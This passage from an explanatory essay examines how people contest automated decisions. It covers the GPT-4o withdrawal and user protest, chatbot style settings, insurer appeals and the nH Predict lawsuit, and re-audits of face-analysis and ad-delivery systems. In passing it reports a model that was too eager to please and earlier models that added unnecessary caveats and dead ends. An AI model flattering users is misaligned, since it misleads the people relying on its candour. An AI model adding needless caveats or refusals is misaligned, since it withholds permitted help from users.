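Users have had more success with protest than with any of these procedures. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for everyone logged in to ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warmth. Users objected loudly, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026 it announced a new retirement date, and according to its release notes it removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

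The protest therefore won about six months, and only for paying subscribers. They had some bargaining power because they could cancel, whereas users of the free version had little. No appeals body heard either side, and OpenAI could withdraw the concession whenever it chose.

The two GPT-4o episodes also show that users disagree about the tradeoff between candour and comfort. In April users complained that the model was too eager to please, and in August users complained that its replacement was too cold. These may have been mostly different people. A developer that responds to whichever complaint is loudest could move the default back and forth.

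OpenAI kept adjusting its newer models, and in January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. In March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer unnecessary dead ends and caveats, and wrote that this version "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and relevance. This is a clearer link between complaints and a system change than Meta has offered for its classifiers, but the release notes contain no measurement of how much the behaviour changed or whether the model now answers more harmful requests.

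### Letting users choose their own settings

OpenAI also responded by giving people more control. ChatGPT users can now pick a base style and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. In its account of the 2025 survey, OpenAI argues that no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, and suggests that it might one day offer several defaults based on different values.

There is a fairly strong case that settings can substitute for contestation where the choice affects only the user. A person who wants blunt criticism can have it the same day, without proving that the default was wrong or persuading a majority, while someone else keeps a gentler style. Settings avoid the problem that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* identifies in public constitutions, and they would have satisfied many people on both sides of the argument over GPT-4o.

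Settings leave the default in place, though, and many people will never change it. A user who doesn't realise that the model is flattering her has no reason to look for a setting. Users who do change the default may choose a degree of comfort that harms them in the long run. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that discourages the model from fostering isolation or emotional reliance, and gave that section the highest authority level, so users cannot override it.

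Harm to third parties is harder to deal with. Suppose the developer added a setting that allowed extremist leaflets for teaching. All 50 recruiters from the earlier example would switch it on, but perhaps only 300 of the 950 legitimate users would bother. Recruiters would then make up 14 percent of the people using the setting, compared with 5 percent of those who originally asked. The teacher would get her leaflet, but every recruiter would get one too, and the people they approached would have had no say in the setting.

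The same problem arose with the tailored political content that many of OpenAI's survey participants wanted. A campaigner might turn on a setting that let the model write a different message for each voter, but the voters who received those messages would not have agreed to the setting and could not turn it off.

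## From a won case to a changed system

A won appeal, like a chatbot setting, usually helps only the person who asked for it. An insurer that loses an appeal pays for one patient's care. To avoid making the same mistake with the next patient, it also has to find and fix the cause.

### The path from a reversal to a fix

Suppose an insurer's software predicts how long patients need to stay in a nursing facility, and the insurer stops paying on the predicted day. A patient appeals and wins another two weeks. Several things have to happen before her result affects anyone else:

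| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Staff log the reversal and the reason for it | The log shows only that the patient won |
| Group | Someone compares it with similar cases | Different reviewers handle the cases and never compare them |
| Trace | An analyst finds out whether the data, model, threshold or policy was at fault | A supplier controls the model, or several faults look the same |
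| Assign | The problem reaches someone who can change its cause | It stays with the appeals team, which has no power over the threshold |
| Fix | That person makes the change | The change costs money or increases the opposite error |
| Retest | Staff run old and new cases through the changed system | They check only the cases that prompted the change |
| Release | The new version replaces the old one everywhere | Some offices or customers keep the old version |

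If each of the seven steps worked four times out of five, independently of the others, only about one reversal in five would lead to a change, because 0.8⁷ is about 0.21. The odds improve when several reversals share a cause, because the insurer has more chances to notice it. But some failures affect every case. If the appeals form has no box for the reason, for example, the insurer can learn little more from a thousand reversals than that something is wrong.

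The reason for a reversal matters because similar reversals can need different fixes. Suppose the insurer examines 100 of them. In 60, the facility had not sent the therapist's notes. In 25, the patient lived alone and had nobody to help her. In the other 15, the reviewer had the same facts as the software but thought the patient should stay longer. The insurer could address the first group with a better request form and the second with a new input to the model. The last 15 reflect a disagreement about the value tradeoff, which is how much risk of sending people home too early the insurer should accept to avoid paying for unnecessary days. An engineer who retrained the model on all 100 reversals without knowing the reasons for them would mostly teach it to approve stays with incomplete paperwork.

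The kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend for contesting a decision could also serve as reason codes. Wrong data about the patient points to an error in the records, a fact the system didn't use points to a missing input, and disagreement between equally good models points to the choice of model. The form would need one more code for reviewers who think the threshold is wrong.

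Outsiders can rarely tell whether a reversed decision led to a change in the system. In the United States, Medicare Advantage plans are a publicly funded, privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people. Many services require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve the care in advance. Insurers have to tell the federal agency in charge how many denials people appealed and whether each appeal succeeded fully, partly or not at all. But the agency does not collect these figures by type of service, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, so nobody can use them to check whether insurers keep losing appeals over, for example, nursing care. The agency is piloting more detailed reporting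 this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

### Who appeals, and what the deployer learns

Even a careful log of reversals is a skewed sample of the insurer's mistakes. Suppose the insurer wrongly denies claims from 1,000 patients in each of two groups. In group A, 20 percent of these patients appeal, and in group B only 5 percent do. In both groups, 80 percent of appeals succeed.

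| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 50 |
| Corrected | 160 | 40 |
| Still recorded as correct denials | 840 | 960 |

If the insurer retrains its software on the corrections, the training data will contain four times as many errors from group A as from group B, although the software was wrong equally often about both. If different faults caused the two groups' denials, engineers will probably find group A's first. Training on the insurer's full records would also teach the software that 84 percent of group A's wrongful denials and 96 percent of group B's were right, because those denials were never corrected. Retraining could therefore make the software less fair than it was before anyone appealed.

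The insurer could correct for this by giving each group B reversal four times as much weight, but to know that four is the right weight, it would need to know how many wronged patients in each group never appealed. It can estimate that by having independent doctors review a random sample of all denials, including those no one appealed. If each group had 5,000 denials, a sample of 200 from each would turn up about 40 wrongful denials per group.

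Appeal rates vary widely. In 2024, according to KFF, people appealed 1.6 percent of denials at Kaiser and 19.9 percent at CVS Health. The figures are not broken down by patients' income, language or state of health, so they don't show which patients go without an appeal.

### What a denial saves the insurer

An insurer may also have a financial reason to leave the fault alone. Suppose it denies a claim worth S. Patients appeal a share a of such denials, the insurer reverses itself in a share r of those appeals, and each appeal costs it c to handle. It initially keeps S every time, but it pays S after all in a share ar of cases and spends c in a share a of them. The average denial therefore saves it

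(1 − ar)S − ac

KFF reports that Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million, or 7.7 percent. People appealed 11.5 percent of the denials (a), and 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least in part (r). The product ar is about 0.093, so insurers kept roughly 91 percent of the value of what they denied, before handling costs. If the care were worth $10,000 and an appeal cost $500 to handle, the average denial would save the insurer about $9,014. The saving would disappear only if handling an appeal cost nearly eight times as much as the care.

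Even if people appealed twice as often and won at the same rate, insurers would still keep 81 percent. Fiala and Husovec's experiment suggests a stronger remedy. Players acting as platforms removed fewer harmless posts when they had to compensate creators who beat them on review. In the $10,000 example, though, the insurer would have to pay about $97,000 for every lost appeal before the average denial stopped saving it money. That average includes justified denials, which should save money. A smaller penalty could deter wrongful denials if the patients they harm appeal more often than others.

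The value of r describes only appealed denials, which are not typical, so it doesn't show that insurers should have approved 80 percent of the other 3.6 million. KFF also notes that some reversals may have happened because the original request lacked documents. Still, if only a quarter of the unappealed denials were wrong, about 900,000 mistakes went uncorrected. The figures cover all denials, including those made without AI.

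The formula also leaves out costs that may restrain an insurer. A patient who goes without rehabilitation may return to hospital at the insurer's expense, and angry members may switch plans. The saving is smaller than S if the patient gets a cheaper treatment, or if her doctor sends a corrected request that the insurer approves. A financial incentive to deny care also doesn't prove that any insurer acted on it.

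The trend gives little sign that insurers learn from the appeals they lose. More than eight in ten appeals succeeded in every year from 2019 to 2024, while the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 percent. If insurers were removing the causes of successful appeals, one might expect the success rate to fall. But it could also stay high because new faults replaced the ones insurers fixed, or because doctors kept sending incomplete requests.

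Comparing insurers by their denial rates can mislead as well. UnitedHealth, one of the two largest, denied the highest share of requests in 2024. But it also required approval for fewer services, and multiplying KFF's two rates gives a different ranking:

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
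| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

When an insurer stops requiring approval for routine care, it no longer receives many requests that it would have granted. Its denial rate then rises even though no patient is worse off. UnitedHealth cut the number of services that needed approval in this period, so its high denial rate alone is weak evidence that it treats patients more harshly.

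### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth is also the defendant in the best-known lawsuit over software and denied care. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the company paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans sued in November 2023.

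The case concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed for care after a hospital stay. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient with a database of six million others and predicts how long she will need care. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgment, told staff to keep nursing stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. If so, the employees who knew most about a patient had little power to correct the software.

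News reports often repeat two misleading numbers from the complaint. The "90% error rate" is the alleged share of appealed denials that were overturned. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, but they cite a KFF study of a different kind of insurance, the Affordable Care Act marketplace plans in 2021. KFF's rate for Medicare Advantage in 2024 was more than 50 times as high, although it covers all services and not only nursing care. The plaintiffs' argument about incentives still holds, since insurers would keep about 91 percent of the denied value even at the higher appeal rate.

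UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the main allegations and any liability. The company accepts that independent reviewers can overturn its denials and restore benefits in individual cases, but rejects the plaintiffs' further claim that no patient can use this process to challenge the system behind the denials.

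No court has yet decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions or whether its predictions are too short. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. Both rest on UnitedHealth's promise that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win by proving that software decided in place of doctors, without proving that the predictions were wrong. UnitedHealth could keep using the same predictions if doctors really made the final decision.

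Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from finishing the official appeals process. Courts normally require this, partly so that an agency can correct its own errors. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins, and pays the few claims that get close to the final stage so that no case reaches a court. At this point in a lawsuit, a judge has to assume that such allegations are true, and if they are, further appeals would have been futile. If the plaintiffs later prove them, winning an appeal at UnitedHealth did not reliably correct even the patient's own case.

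The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs internal documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of its AI Review Board's oversight of the tool and of how the company evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommend care. It may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines, because the court did not consider them relevant to the contract claims. The documents may reveal who chose the tradeoff and why, but without the data and rules outsiders can't measure how many patients the tool sends home too early.

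The case is far from a verdict. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September 2026 she let UnitedHealth add a new defence and asked both sides to propose changes to the remaining deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The new defence concerns the plaintiffs' argument that members overpaid for their plans (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). Refunding premiums would not change nH Predict, but the plaintiffs also want an order stopping the alleged practice.

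### How to tell whether a system has changed

The March order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the software, because the pandemic began soon afterwards and the patients, the requests and the company's other policies may all have changed. If the rate fell after a court case and UnitedHealth said it had fixed the tool, it would also be hard to tell whether the fix caused the drop.

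One solution is to give the old and new versions identical test cases. Suppose independent doctors choose 1,000 past requests and agree that 500 of the patients needed the care and 500 did not. The results before and after a fix might look like this:

| | Needed care but denied | Did not need care but approved | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 100 | 25 | |
| After, first possibility | 60 | 55 | The insurer loosened its threshold |
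| After, second possibility | 60 | 20 | It improved the data or the model |

Wrongful denials fall by 40 whether the insurer loosens its threshold or gets better at telling patients apart. Loosening the threshold changes the insurer's value tradeoff, but an evaluator who counted only wrongful denials couldn't tell which change had happened. Someone who had complained that the insurer cared too little about wrongful denials would have won the argument only if it had loosened the threshold.

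The insurer might have made the improvement without the challenge, since most companies update their software. To check this, the evaluator can run the same requests through the software of a similar insurer that nobody challenged. If the second insurer's wrongful denials fell from 90 to 75 over the same period, general progress could explain about 15 of the 40, leaving 25 that the challenge may have caused. This comparison works only if both insurers would have improved at about the same pace without the challenge.

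Evaluators also need to repeat the test, because a later update can undo a fix. Each round should include some new, secret test cases, since a company that knows the cases can tune its software to them. All of this testing requires access to the system. Anyone could pay to use the face-analysis products in the best-known early re-audit, but an outside doctor can't submit invented patients to nH Predict.

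### The re-audit of face-analysis products

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but often misclassified darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to the companies, then published them with the companies' names.

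*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions, and their overall error rates also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the systems changed, because both audits used the same photographs and the improvements were large. The evidence that the first audit caused the improvements is weaker. Amazon and Kairos did much worse than Microsoft and Face++ in 2018, as one would expect if public criticism had pushed the companies named in the first audit to improve. But nobody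 had tested Amazon and Kairos on the photographs in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs to prepare for.

The audit addressed accuracy, but accurate software doesn't satisfy people who object to companies guessing gender from faces at all. Microsoft went further in 2022 and announced that it would retire the feature.

### What later audits found

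Public criticism has not always worked so well. In *AI auditing*, Birhane and colleagues (2024) reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

Two studies of advertising on Facebook tested changes that followed legal action. In 2019 the company settled a lawsuit over discrimination in ads for housing, jobs and credit. One of its tools found users similar to those on an advertiser's customer list. For these ads, Facebook agreed to offer a version that did not use characteristics such as age and gender. Both versions remained available, so Sapiezynski and colleagues (2022) could compare them in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* by giving them the same customer lists. The modified version did not remove the bias that people had complained about. It could still produce audiences skewed by gender, age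 and race, because other information about users can stand in for the missing characteristics.

In 2022 Meta settled another case, this time with the US Department of Justice, and agreed to change how it selects the people who see housing ads so that they would more closely resemble the audience the advertiser had asked for. Imana and colleagues (2025) bought real ads to test the new system and reported the results in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The system reduced the differences between the two audiences, but it also raised the price of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people.

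Part of the problem was that the settlement counted how often Meta displayed an ad, not how many people saw it. Showing a housing ad ten times to one woman counted the same as showing it once to each of ten women. Meta could therefore meet its target while most of the women who had been missing out on the ad still never saw it.
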